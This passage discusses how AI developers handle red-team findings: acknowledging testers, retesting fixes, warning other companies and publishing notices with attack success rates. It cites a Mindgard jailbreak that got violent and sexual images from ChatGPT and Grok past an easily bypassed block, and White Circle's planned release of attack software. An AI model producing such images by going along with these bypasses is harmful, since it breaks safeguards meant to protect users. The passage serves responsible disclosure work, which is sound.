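Staff should tell the tester whether they reproduced the failure, how serious they think it is, and when they expect to fix it. They should also let the tester attack the new version before they close the finding. If they reject the report, they should explain which policy the model's answer complied with. Mindgard sent OpenAI its findings about violent and sexual images in May 2026 and received only an automated reply, according to MyJoyOnline. The researchers believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but that the block was easy to get around. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. Talking with the testers earlier could have exposed the weak fix.

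Other developers may have the same weakness. In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the jailbreak Mindgard had used on ChatGPT also worked on Grok, a competing model from SpaceXAI. A developer that confirms a serious attack should therefore agree with the tester, before either publishes details, on who will warn the other companies. Relying on informal contacts may leave some companies out. Infobae reported that White Circle shared its results with some AI developers through mutual contacts and planned to release its attack software so that developers could repeat the tests. That would help them check their fixes, but anyone else could use the software too.

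The public needs enough information to judge the fix, but not a working attack. A useful notice would give the affected versions, the general mechanism, the dates of the report and the fix, and whether the developer changed the model, a filter or the product's features. It would also give the attack success rate before and after the fix, the number of attempts, and any change in refusals of harmless requests. For the invented finding, the developer could report that expected failures fell from 25 to 13 in 500 tests.

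It is harder to decide whether to mention that most of the remaining failures involve stylised text. Naming the weakness would help attackers find it, but leaving it out would make the product look safer than it is. The developer could immediately tell companies that build on the model, since they may want to add their own limits. It could tell the public only that one group of images still has a much higher failure rate, then name the group once it has a better fix.

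OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of Astra's system card. One entry, from 22 September 2026, corrects Astra's scores on a health test that staff had run with the wrong settings. Developers could keep the same kind of log for red-team findings, adding an entry whenever a fix fails, a finding is reopened or a retest changes the reported rate.
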